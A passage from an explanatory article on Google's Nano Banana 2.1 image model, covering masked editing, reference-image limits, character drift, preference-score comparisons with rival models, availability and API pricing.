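where m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. Outside the region, the new image is multiplied by zero and the original pixel remains. Along the edge, m can take values in between. At 0.5, the software averages the two images, which softens the join.

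Google doesn't promise that 2.1 will leave the rest of the image unchanged. 新智元's account of masks goes further than Google's claim for Google Pics. According to Gangwar, Google says only that the model makes fewer unrequested changes, which suggests that it still makes some. In Google's tests, people preferred 2.1's masked edits to its predecessor's by a wide margin, but they could have preferred them even if the background had changed slightly.

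A developer who needs a guarantee that nothing outside the region changes can paste the original pixels back there after the model has finished, but the edited picture has to line up with the original. If the original photograph measures 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, 2.1 returns a 3:2 picture of 5,056 by 3,392 pixels at 4K. Enlarged to 6,000 pixels wide, that picture would be about 4,025 pixels high, because Google's 3:2 format isn't exactly 3:2. The developer would have to crop or squeeze the extra 25 rows, and the wrong choice would shift the edited cup slightly against the table. The model may also have moved the cup a little during the edit.

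The mask must also include shadows and reflections. If the cup turns red but its reflection in a steel teapot lies outside the mask, pasting back the original pixels will restore the reflection's old color.

### The gap that Imagen left

Google used to offer a model that accepted mask files. In *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026), a thread on a Google developer forum, one developer describes an app that let users draw masks and sent them to an editing version of Imagen 3. On 23 March, Google emailed the developer that it would retire the model on 30 June and recommended moving to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana. The developer found no sign that this model accepted a mask image, and Imagen 4 had no equivalent editing version.

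Another developer in the thread planned to switch to Flux Fill, a competing model, and complained that providers were all moving toward text-based models with "soft-masks", which are less accurate. A soft mask seems to mean a region that the model tries to respect but that no software enforces. Two developers' comments don't show how many apps the retirement affected, but the technical problem they describe is real.

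Nano Banana 2.1 fills only part of this gap. It suits someone who wants to circle a cup and make it red. It is a poor replacement in an app that relies on exact masks, such as one car dealers use to put cleaner backgrounds behind used cars. The car has to stay unchanged, since an edit that smoothed out a dent would mislead buyers. The app's developer could use 2.1 for the background and paste the original car back in, but Imagen's users would have to build and test that step themselves.

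Google's later advice could also lead these developers to the wrong model. Google now calls the original Nano Banana a legacy model and recommends that its users move to Nano Banana 2 Lite, but it also says Lite is not optimized for multiple reference images or a series of edits. Nano Banana 2.1 is therefore the more sensible choice for an editing app.

### What reference images add

The prompt should explain what each reference image is for. In one of Google's examples, the model takes a blue floral dress from the first image and puts it on the woman in the second.

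The model must determine what to copy from each reference image and what to ignore. If the prompt is only "use this woman" and the photograph shows her in a garden, the model might also copy her clothes, her pose, the garden or the afternoon light. It also has to adapt what it copies. For example, Google's prompt for putting a logo on a T-shirt includes an instruction that the logo should follow the folds of the fabric.

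According to Google DeepMind, Nano Banana 2's characters did not always match the input images, and the model occasionally copied and pasted from an input image when editing. A pasted handbag might keep its bright studio lighting in a street scene at dusk.

Google's October guide gives these limits for reference images:

| Model | Objects | Characters | Style references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 and Nano Banana 2 | 10 | 4 | None listed |
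| Nano Banana Pro | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 14 | None listed | None listed |

Each row adds up to 14, so the figures look like different ways of dividing the same total.

In February, Raisinghani gave higher figures for Nano Banana 2: up to five characters and 14 objects. But Google's developer guide listed four characters and ten objects for that model in May, and the October guide gives both models the same limits, so the limits did not fall with the new model.

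Different ways of counting explain most of the gap. Five characters and 14 objects would need 19 pictures if each had its own, but Google Cloud allows only 14 images per prompt for Nano Banana 2. The February figures must therefore be separate maximums, unless one picture shows several subjects. The announcement includes a sample prompt for "14 characters and items", which counts both kinds together. Counting doesn't explain why the number of characters fell from five to four. Google may have found the fifth face unreliable, or it may have used the figure for Pro in the announcement.

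The limit of four characters is probably a guide to quality rather than a strict cutoff. Google's sample code for 2.1 sends five pictures and asks for "an office group photo of these people", which exceeds the limit by one if each picture shows a different person. But Google may have written the sample for Pro and changed only the model's name. The guide also doesn't make clear whether two photographs of the same person count once or twice, because it refers to four "images of characters" in one place and four "characters" in another.

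Few published results show how well the models work near these limits. Google DeepMind's February card reports a score for edits with one to three input images, but not for edits with 14. It is worth testing a group portrait with ten props before promising one to a client.

### Why faces and products drift

Drift is the gradual change in a person or product over a series of edits. A user might change the background, then the jacket, then the lighting, and find that the person no longer looks quite the same. Google hasn't explained how this happens in its models, but the way the models handle images suggests a likely cause.

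If the model redraws the whole picture for every edit, it redraws the face even when the user asks only for a new jacket. It has to fill in any detail that the tokens miss. Suppose the person has a small mole on one cheek. The first edit might blur it, and the second might remove it as a blemish. The third edit then starts from a picture without the mole, so the model is unlikely to restore it unless it also receives the original as input.

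Small errors can build up in two ways. If each edit changes the face by about the same amount, s, in a random direction, the typical total change after n edits is

s × √n,

because some of the changes cancel out. If every edit pushes the face in the same direction, the total is

s × n.

After nine edits, random changes would alter the face three times as much as one edit would, while consistent changes, such as smoothing the skin slightly each time, would alter it nine times as much.

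Faces suffer especially because people notice tiny differences in them and a face often takes up little of the picture. A standing figure 1,000 pixels tall has a head about 130 pixels high and 100 wide. By Google's token counts, that head would get about 14 tokens at 1K, while a close-up that filled half the picture would get 560. Even at 4K, the standing figure's head would get only about 31. If the counts reflect what the network generates, faces should drift more in full-length pictures than in portraits. Small product details such as logos, stitching and buttons have the same problem.

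Google recommends editing through conversation and says that 2.1 is more consistent over several turns. In the API, a developer continues a conversation by giving the ID of the previous exchange, which may let the model use earlier pictures as well as the latest one. That would help with the mole, but Google doesn't say how much weight the model gives to the original. Google DeepMind tested Nano Banana 2 on multi-turn editing but didn't include a multi-turn score in the model's card.

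Users can reduce drift by making fewer edits in a row. To change the background, jacket and lighting, they can ask for all three at once, or edit the original photograph each time instead of the latest version. For a set of views of one person, Google recommends including earlier generated images in later prompts. This helps when the model has invented something that must stay the same, such as the back of a jacket, but it can also pass on mistakes. Sending the original photograph alongside the best generated one gives the model both the real face and the invented jacket.

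### One fashion model, five products, six scenes

新智元 describes a test of reference images by a user called BG-VC. BG-VC supplied a photograph of a fashion model and separate pictures of a top, a skirt, a bag, a pair of shoes and some earrings, then asked for photographs of her in six scenes. The woman walks in some and sits or leans against a counter in others. 新智元 reports that BG-VC needed no second attempts and that the face, clothes, bag and earrings stayed consistent.

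The request uses one of the four characters and five of the ten objects that the documentation allows. A clothing shop making a similar request could number the pictures in its prompt and state that the woman in picture 1 wears the top from picture 2, and so on. It should also ask the model to ignore the clothes in her original photograph.

The product photographs don't fully specify how the items should look in the edit. If the bag's picture shows only the front, the model has to generate the back without a reference when the woman walks away from the camera. The earrings may look as large as the bag in their close-up photograph, so the prompt should give their size. A cream top may look white under studio lights and yellow at sunset, so the model has to estimate how much of the color comes from the fabric.

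Six separate requests with the same references would be more reliable than one request for all six scenes, since Google warns that the model doesn't always return the number of images requested. The shop would pay for the reference images six times, but a mistake in the café scene could not carry over into the beach scene. Details that none of the references show, such as nail polish, might still vary. To keep them the same, the shop could add the best of the first few results as a seventh reference.

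The earrings are the hardest item to check. In a full-length picture at 1K, a two-centimeter earring would be about 11 pixels high, smaller than the average area one token covers. At that size, the model could leave a small pearl off a hoop without anyone noticing. The shop should make at least one close-up and compare it with the real earring, since customers will expect to receive what they see.

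If the earring is wrong in one scene, the shop can circle it and send the earring's photograph again. If the face is also wrong, regenerating the scene from the original references would be better, because several repairs in a row could cause new drift.

BG-VC's result is encouraging. Six successes in a row would happen about once in 64 tries if only half of such pictures came out right, and about half the time if 90% did. But people are more likely to post their successes than their failures, and 新智元 judged the pictures by eye. Six pictures are also too few to show how often the model changes a button or a hem, which a shop with 500 products would need to know.

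## How good is it compared with earlier models and competitors?

Nano Banana 2.1 is better than Nano Banana 2 and probably better than Nano Banana Pro at most tasks, but OpenAI's best image models still seem to be better. The evidence comes from Google's own tests, public voting on Arena and a few small comparisons. Google's tests are the most detailed, but the October ones don't include competitors.

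### What a preference score means

In most of Google's tests, a judge chooses the better of two images that different models made from the same prompt. After many comparisons, software calculates the scores that best fit each model's wins and losses. Google DeepMind calls these scores Elo ratings, after the chess ranking system.

In the standard Elo formula, if model A scores d points more than model B, the chance that a judge prefers A's image is

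1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A 60-point lead gives a win rate of about 59%, a 128-point lead 68% and a 400-point lead 91%. Google DeepMind doesn't state its formula in the February model card, so the win rates below assume the usual scale.

If judges could call a tie, the percentage counts each tie as half a win. A 59% win rate could then mean that 2.1 won 49 comparisons out of 100, tied 20 and lost 31.

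The average can also hide differences between prompts. Judges might have no preference on 82 prompts out of 100 and always choose 2.1 on the other 18, which also gives 59%. Someone whose work resembled those 18 prompts would then see a big improvement, while other users would notice none.

### Google's October results

These are the main preference scores from the 2.1 model card. The win rates in the last column are calculated from the leads.

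| Test | Nano Banana 2.1 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Lead over Nano Banana 2 | Win rate against Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, with thinking | 1050 ± 14 | 990 ± 7 | 935 ± 8 | 60 | 59% |
| Overall preference, without thinking | 1015 ± 13 | 990 ± 7 | 935 ± 8 | 25 | 54% |
| Mask-based editing | 1049 | 965 | 927 | 84 | 62% |
| Multi-character consistency | 1106 | 978 | — | 128 | 68% |

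The overall preference test covers images made from a written prompt. Because both models' scores are uncertain, the 60-point lead has a margin of error of about 16 points, which puts the win rate between 56% and 61%. 新智元 reports the editing and consistency scores without margins of error. If those margins are about the same size, both leads are too large to be due to chance.

The model improved most in multi-character consistency, or keeping several people recognizable at once. This fits Google's emphasis on subject consistency when it announced the model. The improvement matters for comic strips, advertising campaigns and other work with recurring characters.

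A preference score doesn't measure how often a model fails. Suppose judges always choose the image that gets every character right when only one does, and otherwise pick at random. A 68% win rate would then mean that the new model's failure rate was about 35 percentage points lower. A drop from 40% to 5% would make 2.1 dependable enough for a comic strip, but a drop from 90% to 55% would not. Google hasn't published failure rates that would let a buyer tell which case is closer to the truth.

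### How much of the lead comes from thinking?

With thinking turned off, Nano Banana 2.1 loses more than half of its lead over Nano Banana 2 in overall preference. Blanco, citing the news site RuntimeWire, gives its score without thinking as 1015, which is 35 points lower. The remaining 25-point lead has a margin of error of about 15 points, so 2.1 could win from 51% to 56% of comparisons with Nano Banana 2. Most people would struggle to notice a difference that small in everyday use.

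Thinking matters for infographics too, where the factual accuracy score drops from 0.521 to 0.328 without it.

The thinking level is therefore worth checking before judging the model. If 2.1 uses minimal thinking by default, as Nano Banana 2 does, developers who don't change the setting will get results closer to the 1015 score than to the 1050 that Google lists first.

It isn't clear whether Nano Banana 2 had thinking on in the October test, but this probably matters little, because thinking and search together added only six points to its overall preference score in February. The larger effect of thinking in 2.1 may come from its newer base model, which could be better at planning a picture, or from harder prompts in Google's test.

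2.1's lead over Pro holds up better. Without thinking, 2.1 is still 80 points ahead in overall preference, a win rate of about 61%, and 新智元 reports that it beat Pro on every test in the card. By contrast, in February Pro scored at least as high as the plain version of Nano Banana 2 on five of six editing tests.

### Who judged the images, and on which prompts?

Google DeepMind described its evaluation method in the February model card and probably used a similar one in October. It assembled new sets of prompts to test particular abilities, such as rendering text or combining several products in one picture. It also used prompts drawn from popular uses of the first Nano Banana and Pro, to check that the new model had not become worse at them.

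Both kinds could favor Google. The company knows which abilities its engineers worked on and can write more prompts that test them. The popular uses come from people who had already chosen a Google model, so they may leave out tasks that Google's models did so badly that users went elsewhere.

In the model card, Google DeepMind calls the comparisons human evaluations but doesn't give the number of judges, their experience or the time they spent on each pair. These details matter because a professional retoucher who zooms in would notice a missing shirt button, while someone who glances at two small pictures would probably choose the one with nicer light.

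The error margins suggest that there were many comparisons. If they are 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points requires roughly 2,400 comparisons between evenly matched models, and a margin of 7 requires about 9,500. But the margins only cover random error from the limited number of votes, so they would be just as narrow if every prompt happened to suit 2.1.

### Why the February and October scores don't match

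Nano Banana 2.1 scored 1050 for overall preference in October, compared with 990 for Nano Banana 2 and 935 for Pro. Google DeepMind had given the two older models higher scores in February, 1073 and 1021, so comparing 2.1's score with the February figures would misleadingly make it look worse than Nano Banana 2.

Neither of the older models had gotten worse. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 points to every model would not change any win rate. Google seems to center the scale on 1,000. In eight of the nine February tests, the entries' scores average between 997 and 1,001, and in the ninth they average 990. The four October scores for overall preference (two for 2.1 and one each for Nano Banana 2 and Pro) also average just under 1,000.

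A model's score depends on the other models in the test. The February group included three that scored below 950, which pushed Nano Banana 2 and Pro well above the middle. The October group had no models that weak and added a stronger one, so both older models' scores fell.

The gap between the two older models hardly changed between Google's two rounds of testing, from 52 points in February to 55 in October. This is a good sign that Google's method gives consistent results.

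### The missing competitors

In February, Google DeepMind compared Nano Banana 2 with OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite and xAI's Grok Imagine Image Pro. The table uses the plain version of Nano Banana 2. The margins range from 5 to 12 points.

| February test | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | OpenAI | ByteDance | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 1073 | 1021 | 1047 | 928 | 906 |
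| Visual quality | 1129 | 1043 | 975 | 759 | 953 |
| General editing | 1047 | 1051 | 995 | 937 | 989 |
| Editing characters | 1049 | 1050 | 1025 | 894 | 972 |
| Creative editing | 1031 | 1004 | 1017 | 938 | 1016 |
| Editing objects and surroundings | 1018 | 1042 | 976 | 946 | 1022 |
| Editing with 1–3 input images | 1016 | 1056 | 1014 | 951 | — |
| Changing the style | 1031 | 1045 | 996 | 984 | 1021 |

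Nano Banana 2 beat GPT-Image 1.5 by 154 points on visual quality but by only 26 on overall preference. Judges probably thought GPT-Image 1.5's images were less attractive but often closer to the prompt. The two models tied at editing with several input images.

Nano Banana 2.1 leads Nano Banana 2 by 60 points, and Nano Banana 2 led GPT-Image 1.5 by 26. Together, these leads suggest that people would prefer 2.1 to GPT-Image 1.5 about 62% of the time, assuming both rounds used similar prompts and judges. OpenAI has since released the GPT Image 2 series, so this comparison is out of date.

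Google has not explained why the October comparison covers only its own models. Each additional model requires thousands more human judgments, and Google may have seen 2.1 as an update that it only needed to compare with the models it would replace. But Google did collect those extra judgments in February, when its new model ranked first. A full comparison in October would probably have put at least one OpenAI model above 2.1.

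### How it ranks on Arena

Arena is a better source for comparisons with competitors because Google doesn't choose the prompts or the voters. Visitors compare images from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. 新智元 reports these rankings from the launch of 2.1:

| Arena ranking | Nano Banana 2.1 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing with several images | 4th | 7th |
| Text-to-image | 5th | 11th |
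| Editing a single image | 6th | 14th |

Nano Banana 2.1 ranked fourth for editing with several images, behind three OpenAI GPT Image models, so Google ranked second among developers. This kind of editing was also the area where OpenAI had come closest to Nano Banana 2 in Google's February tests.

The rankings support Google's claim that 2.1 improves on its predecessor at both generation and editing. They don't show by how much, because models several places apart can have nearly equal scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of Arena's rankings for 23–29 November, shows a six-point gap between 22nd and 30th place on the general chatbot list. By the standard formula, the 22nd-place model would beat the 30th-place model 51% of the time. Image models may be further apart, but a move from 14th to 6th could still be a smaller improvement than it sounds.

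IT之家 also notes that the votes measure people's tastes rather than the models' ability, that differences within the margin of error count as ties, and that scores from separate lists aren't comparable. Voters may try short, playful prompts more often than the long instructions a design agency would write.

Arena ranks a new model only after it has collected a certain number of votes. Nano Banana 2.1 was ranked within a day of release, so Arena had probably been testing it beforehand. Developers who test several versions before release can choose the one with the best score, which may be partly due to luck. There is no evidence that Google did this with 2.1, but a ranking from a few weeks later would be more reliable than one from launch day.

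By late November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had entered the text-to-image list with a score of 1296, in 11th place, where Nano Banana 2 had been in early October. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model.

A second public ranking, Design Arena, also suggests that OpenAI leads. EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reports that various GPT Image 2.x models placed above SenseNova U1 Pro, a Chinese model that came sixth for both generation and editing in November. The article relies on a report supplied to the site and is mainly about the Chinese model, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's strength than of Google's position.

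### What smaller tests add

Professionals may want different things from an image than Arena's voters do. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which thirteen production professionals rated leading models for Everypixel, which itself offers image generation. They found GPT Image 2 best for precise commercial work, with realistic images that followed the prompt closely, but slow. Nano Banana 2 suited people who wanted to try many versions quickly. Qwen Image 2 did well at controlled editing, and FLUX.2 Pro at detailed finishing.

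The test predates 2.1, whose better editing could change some of those recommendations. The broader conclusion is likely to last longer. Rebules argues that the best models are now so good that the choice depends on the job, and that production teams increasingly use several. An agency might sketch twenty ideas in a fast model and finish the chosen one in a slower, more precise model.

GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs in Everypixel's overall comparison, but it had no statistically clear advantage when the professionals compared the two directly. An overall score combines results from many pairings, so it can differ from the result of any one of them.

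Unlike Google, The Decoder found that Pro usually makes better images in practice, according to Blanco, although it costs about four times as much at 1K. For its published test, the site asked each model for a horse riding an astronaut and compared the better of two attempts from each. Pro's picture had more natural colors and proportions, while the horse in 2.1's picture looked like a pony.

Blanco rightly treats this as an anecdote. Going by Google's scores, judges would choose 2.1 over Pro about 66% of the time, so Pro should still win about one comparison in three. The prompt is also deliberately strange. Models are trained on many pictures of people on horses and very few of the reverse, and Pro's larger base model may cope better with scenes that are rare in its training data. If so, Pro could be the better choice for surreal advertising and 2.1 for ordinary product shots.

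Google calls 2.1 "the more efficient counterpart" to Pro, a modest description given that 2.1 beat Pro on every test in its model card. Google may be protecting sales of the more expensive model, or it may know that Pro is better at some demanding tasks the tests don't cover. The Decoder expects the next big improvement in quality to come from a Pro model, Gemini 4 Argon.

Blanco suggests that readers take 20 prompts from their own work and run each one through 2.1, Nano Banana 2 and Pro. This is a good way to find large differences, such as a model that ruins a company's logo every time, but it can't confirm small ones. If 2.1's true win rate against Nano Banana 2 is 59%, it would win on about 12 of the 20 prompts, but it would also win at least that many a quarter of the time if the two models were equally good. Reliably detecting a 59% win rate would take around 250 comparisons.

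### The weaknesses Google admits

Nano Banana 2.1 probably has the same problems as its predecessor with lettering, telling left from right, and character consistency, but to a lesser degree. According to 新智元, Google still lists small text and 3D reasoning as weaknesses.

3D reasoning means working out how a scene fits together in space. A model needs it to draw the back of a chair from a photograph of the front, or to make a shadow fall away from a lamp. It also helps with relative size, so The Decoder's pony may be an example of this weakness. An architect who asks for a room from a new angle should check that the windows are still on the right walls.

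Left and right are difficult for the model partly because the words are ambiguous. If a woman in a portrait faces the viewer, her left hand is on the right side of the picture. A prompt for "a ring on the left hand" could mean either hand, and the model may put the ring on the wrong one even when the context makes the meaning clear.

The consistency scores are compatible with the admitted weakness, because judges can prefer 2.1's characters by a wide margin even if the faces still change sometimes. An occasional failure means another attempt at a family's holiday card, but a publisher making a 40-page picture book needs someone to check every page. If the model had a 95% chance of getting the hero right on each page, only about 13% of such books would have all 40 pages correct on the first try.

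Google DeepMind also warned that Nano Banana 2 could occasionally be slow or time out. Preference tests don't measure these problems because the judges see only finished images.

### What early complaints can show

On 7 October, the day after the release, the German site OnlineMarketing.de reported that some Reddit users thought 2.1 followed instructions less well than its predecessor and refused more requests. These complaints and Google's results could both be accurate. If people prefer 2.1 in 59% of comparisons, then out of 1,000 users who each tried one prompt in both models, about 410 would prefer the older model's result, and complaints from a few dozen of them would be enough to fill a Reddit thread.

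People also complained about the previous model, Nano Banana 2. TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’* covers Reddit users who thought it had become worse. Such complaints appear whether or not a new model has come out, so they are weak evidence about 2.1's quality. Some may be about the app rather than the model, since Google can change the thinking level or safety filters without changing the model's name.

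The complaint about refusals deserves more attention because Google's tests could easily miss the problem. A judge can't compare two images if one model refuses the prompt, and Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the February card whether it counts a refusal as a loss or leaves the prompt out. If it leaves such prompts out, a model could refuse many more requests without its score falling.

A Reddit post can't settle this either, especially if the user doesn't share the prompt. A fair test would run several hundred harmless prompts several times each in both models, with the same settings, and count the refusals. The prompts would include some that a strict filter might block by mistake, such as a request for a medical diagram or a battle scene.

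## Where can people use it, and what does it cost?

Most people can use Nano Banana 2.1 through AI Mode or the Gemini app, where Google doesn't charge by the image. Developers pay for every token they send and receive. Google halved the price of the images themselves, but it seems to have raised the other rates, so the saving depends on the job.

### AI Mode in Search

In AI Mode, a user can make or edit an image in the same conversation as a search. Someone with a shady balcony might upload a photo of it, ask which plants would grow there, and then ask for a picture of the balcony with those plants in pots. If the pots look too large, the user can ask for smaller ones in the next message.

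According to Google's June help page, *Create and edit images in AI Mode*, users must be at least 18 to create and edit images in AI Mode. The page lists 18 supported languages, including English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, but not German or Italian. Google may have added languages since then.

AI Mode supports more languages than its image feature does. *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025) announced support for more than 35 new languages and availability in over 200 countries and territories. Some people can therefore search in their own language but may have to switch to another to make an image.

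The largest expansion of image-making in Search came with Nano Banana 2 in February, when Raisinghani announced 141 new countries and territories and eight more languages for AI Mode and Lens. Google's *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search* covers an earlier, English-only expansion to nearly 120 countries and territories, in which Google offered Gemini 3 Pro only to paying subscribers.

For AI Mode users, the main change in October was the model. 杨 reports that Google was introducing 2.1 gradually, so two people making the same request that week could have gotten images from different models. 杨 mentions no new countries, languages or account rules, and no daily image limit. 杨 names AI Mode but not Lens, so it is unclear whether Lens changed models at the same time.

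AI Mode users may not get 4K images either. 杨 mentions the 1K, 2K and 4K sizes only for developers, and Google could use a smaller size in Search to save time and money. Anyone who needs a print-quality picture can check the size of the downloaded image before printing it.

### The Gemini app and other Google products

In the Gemini app, the image model is separate from the chat model the user selects. When Google released Nano Banana 2 in February, it used that model for images with all three chat options (Fast, Thinking and Pro). Subscribers to the paid Google AI Pro and Ultra plans could still regenerate an image with Nano Banana Pro from the three-dot menu. That option is worth trying if 2.1 handles an unusual scene poorly.

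Google changed free accounts in the same week that it released 2.1. Moon (2026) reports in *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* that free users would lose the Flash and Pro chat models. Image generation runs on a different model, so they wouldn't necessarily lose it, but Google could also have reduced the number of images they can make.

杨 lists five other places where Google was introducing 2.1:

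| Product | What people use it for |
|---|---|
| Google AI Studio | Trying models in a browser and setting up access to the API |
| Flow | Making videos |
| Stitch | Designing screens for apps and websites |
| Google Ads | Making pictures for advertisements |
| Gemini Enterprise | Using Google's models within a company |

Google Pics got the new model about six weeks later, and Gangwar reports that the rollout could take up to three days. Google applied the model to all of the tool's existing image features. Pics had been available to all eligible users for just over two months by then, so its early reviews describe Nano Banana 2 or another older model.

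Companies can also use Google's image models through its cloud platform, which adds dedicated support, compliance features and reserved capacity. For Nano Banana 2, Google Cloud limits input to 500 MB in total and 7 MB for each file uploaded directly. A detailed 4K image saved in a lossless format can easily exceed 7 MB, so a company may have to compress its 4K output or put it in Google's cloud storage before editing it.

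### What developers pay

The Nano Banana 2 prices below come from Google's pricing page as of March. The 2.1 prices come from press reports, so developers should check them against the current page before budgeting.

| Price | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.50 | $1.50 | 3 times as much |
| Text and thinking output, per million tokens | $3.00 | $7.50 | 2.5 times as much |
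| Image output, per million tokens | $60.00 | $30.00 | Half |
| One 1K image | $0.067 | $0.034 | Half |
| One 2K image | $0.101 | $0.050 | Half |
| One 4K image | $0.151 | $0.076 | Half |

The image prices are the best supported because they match the figures Blanco reports. The $7.50 rate matches the output price on ModelIndex.ai. The input rate has the least support.

The increases make sense if Google charges for text at the base model's rates. Nano Banana 2's rates of $0.50 and $3 matched those of its base model, Gemini 3 Flash, and Google explicitly ties Nano Banana Pro's text prices to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nano Banana 2.1 uses a newer base model, so its text prices probably changed to match that model's.

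Google had no free tier for Nano Banana 2 in the API, but a new developer doesn't have to spend much to try the models. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that Google cut the minimum prepayment from $10 to $5 in September. At the reported rates, $5 buys about 148 simple 1K images from 2.1, or 74 from Nano Banana 2. Google says it doesn't use paying customers' content to improve its products.

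Blanco reports a new price of $0.0336 for a 1K image from 2.1, the same price that MyArchitectAI's *Nano Banana API Pricing (2026)* listed for Nano Banana 2 Lite in August. Lite is designed to be faster, and it may still be cheaper overall if its text and input rates are lower. But developers who chose Lite only for its image price now have reason to compare the two.

The other models cost more per image. At 1K, the original Nano Banana cost 3.9 cents in March and Pro cost 13.4 cents, about four times as much as 2.1. At 4K, Pro cost 24 cents, about three times as much as 2.1.

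Google's batch service processes requests in bulk, with a delay, for half the standard price. A 1K image from Nano Banana 2 already cost 3.4 cents that way, the same as one from 2.1 at the standard rate. Developers who can wait for their images, such as a shop that makes its catalog overnight, may therefore save nothing by switching to 2.1 at that rate, and they would pay more for the input. If Google offers its usual batch discount on 2.1, the price would fall to about 1.7 cents per image.

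### Is it really half the price?

The saving is close to half for a short prompt with little thinking. It shrinks when the developer sends many reference images or raises the thinking level, and it can disappear.

If the image token counts haven't changed, 2.1 saves $30 per million image tokens. It costs $4.50 more per million thinking tokens and $1 more per million input tokens. For a request with N image tokens, T tokens of thinking and other text output, and I input tokens, 2.1 is cheaper as long as

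4.5 × T + 1 × I < 30 × N.

A 1K image has 1,120 tokens, so the saving is 3.36 cents. About 7,500 thinking tokens or 33,600 input tokens would cancel it. For a 4K image, it would take 16,800 thinking tokens or 75,600 input tokens.

Reference images alone can't cancel the saving. Google Cloud counts 14 of them as 15,680 input tokens, whose cost offsets a little under half of the saving at 1K. But reference images and thinking together can make 2.1 more expensive than its predecessor.

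The table gives the cost of 1,000 images with a 100-token prompt. The costs in the rows without thinking are slightly too low for both models, because even the minimal level can use some thinking tokens.

| Request | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, 1K | $67.25 | $33.75 | −50% |
| Plain prompt, 1K, 2,000 thinking tokens | $73.25 | $48.75 | −33% |
| 14 reference images, 1K | $75.09 | $57.27 | −24% |
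| 14 reference images, 1K, 2,000 thinking tokens | $81.09 | $72.27 | −11% |
| 14 reference images, 1K, 5,000 thinking tokens | $90.09 | $94.77 | +5% |
| 14 reference images, 4K, 2,000 thinking tokens | $165.09 | $114.27 | −31% |

The number of tokens per input image is uncertain for Nano Banana 2.1. Google's pricing page lists 560 tokens per input image for Nano Banana Pro, half of Google Cloud's figure for Nano Banana 2. If 2.1 uses the lower count, the edit with 14 reference images and no thinking would cost 36% less than before, rather than 24% less.

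The amount of thinking matters more, and Google hasn't published typical figures for 2.1. The table assumes that both models use the same number of thinking tokens. If a developer used Nano Banana 2 with almost no thinking and then turned thinking up for 2.1, only 4,480 extra thinking tokens, billed at the full $7.50 rate, would cancel the saving at 1K.

This makes the headline price less attractive than it looks, because more than half of 2.1's lead over its predecessor in overall preference depends on thinking. Developers get the full discount only when they use the model without thinking, which gives a smaller improvement.

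Developers can measure how the thinking level affects the cost of their own requests. The Interactions API, Google's newer method of calling its models, returns the number of thinking tokens in the `total_thought_tokens` field. Running 50 typical prompts at each thinking level would give a reasonable estimate of the monthly bill.

Choosing a lower thinking level is a safer way to control cost than setting a low limit on output tokens. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google counts thinking toward this limit, cuts the response off when it is reached, and still charges for the thinking. If the same rule applies to 2.1, a developer could pay for the thinking and never receive the image.

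Long editing conversations also reduce the saving if Google charges for the earlier pictures again on each turn. Suppose a user uploads a photograph and makes ten edits at 1K. The first request includes one picture, the second two, and the tenth ten, for a total of 55 input images. Not counting thinking, the conversation would cost about 43 cents with 2.1 and 70 cents with Nano Banana 2, a saving of 39%.

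Search grounding doesn't add to the input bill in the same way. Google charged Nano Banana 2 users for the searches, but not for the text and pictures the model retrieved.

Failed attempts can affect the total cost more than any of these rates. For the edit with 14 reference images and 2,000 thinking tokens, 2.1 is only 11% cheaper per attempt. But if half of Nano Banana 2's results were usable and 70% of 2.1's were, each usable image would cost 10.3 cents instead of 16.2 cents, a saving of 36%. These success rates are hypothetical, but better consistency should save money on jobs like this.

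For many businesses, employees' time will cost much more than the images. An employee who earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds checking an image costs the company about 17 cents, five times the price of a 1K image from 2.1. A shop that checks every picture should care more about how often the model gets the picture right than about a price difference of three cents.

### What happens to Nano Banana 2?

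On 6 October, the day it released 2.1, Google deprecated Nano Banana 2 in the API, meaning that it plans to retire the model. In its release notes, Google told developers to move to 2.1 and wrote "no shutdown date announced", although it reportedly listed 29 October as the earliest possible date.

Google doesn't seem to have shut down Nano Banana 2 on 29 October. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices that runs to 3 December, doesn't mention a shutdown. That isn't conclusive, because Google doesn't always post a notice on the day a model goes offline. For example, it announced in June that Imagen 4 would close on 17 August, but the release notes have no entry for that day. Still, Google doesn't appear to have announced a date for Nano Banana 2 in advance, as it did for Imagen 4.

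On 14 October, eight days after the deprecation, Google still labeled Nano Banana 2 "Stable" in its list of models. Google uses that label for names that point to one specific model, which usually doesn't change. Google doesn't promise to keep a stable model available for any particular length of time.

Recent cases suggest that Google could still retire the model at short notice, even though it hasn't announced a shutdown date. On 18 September, Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. It deprecated two of them on 2 November and began sending their traffic to newer models on 1 December. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google's video model Veo 3.1 had no announced shutdown date until 30 September, when Google updated its documentation to list one just 22 days later.

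Google sometimes gives no warning before it replaces a model. It deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October, only eight weeks after general release, and started sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day.

Google has given users of its image models a little more notice. Imagen 4 users got about nine weeks, and developers using the preview version of Nano Banana 2 got four. A similar notice period for the full version would be enough for a simple app, but tight for a company that has to retest thousands of product pictures.

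If Google retires the model by shutting it down, requests to the old name will fail, so developers will find out immediately. Google could instead route those requests automatically to a newer model at the newer model's rates, as it has done with several recent text models.

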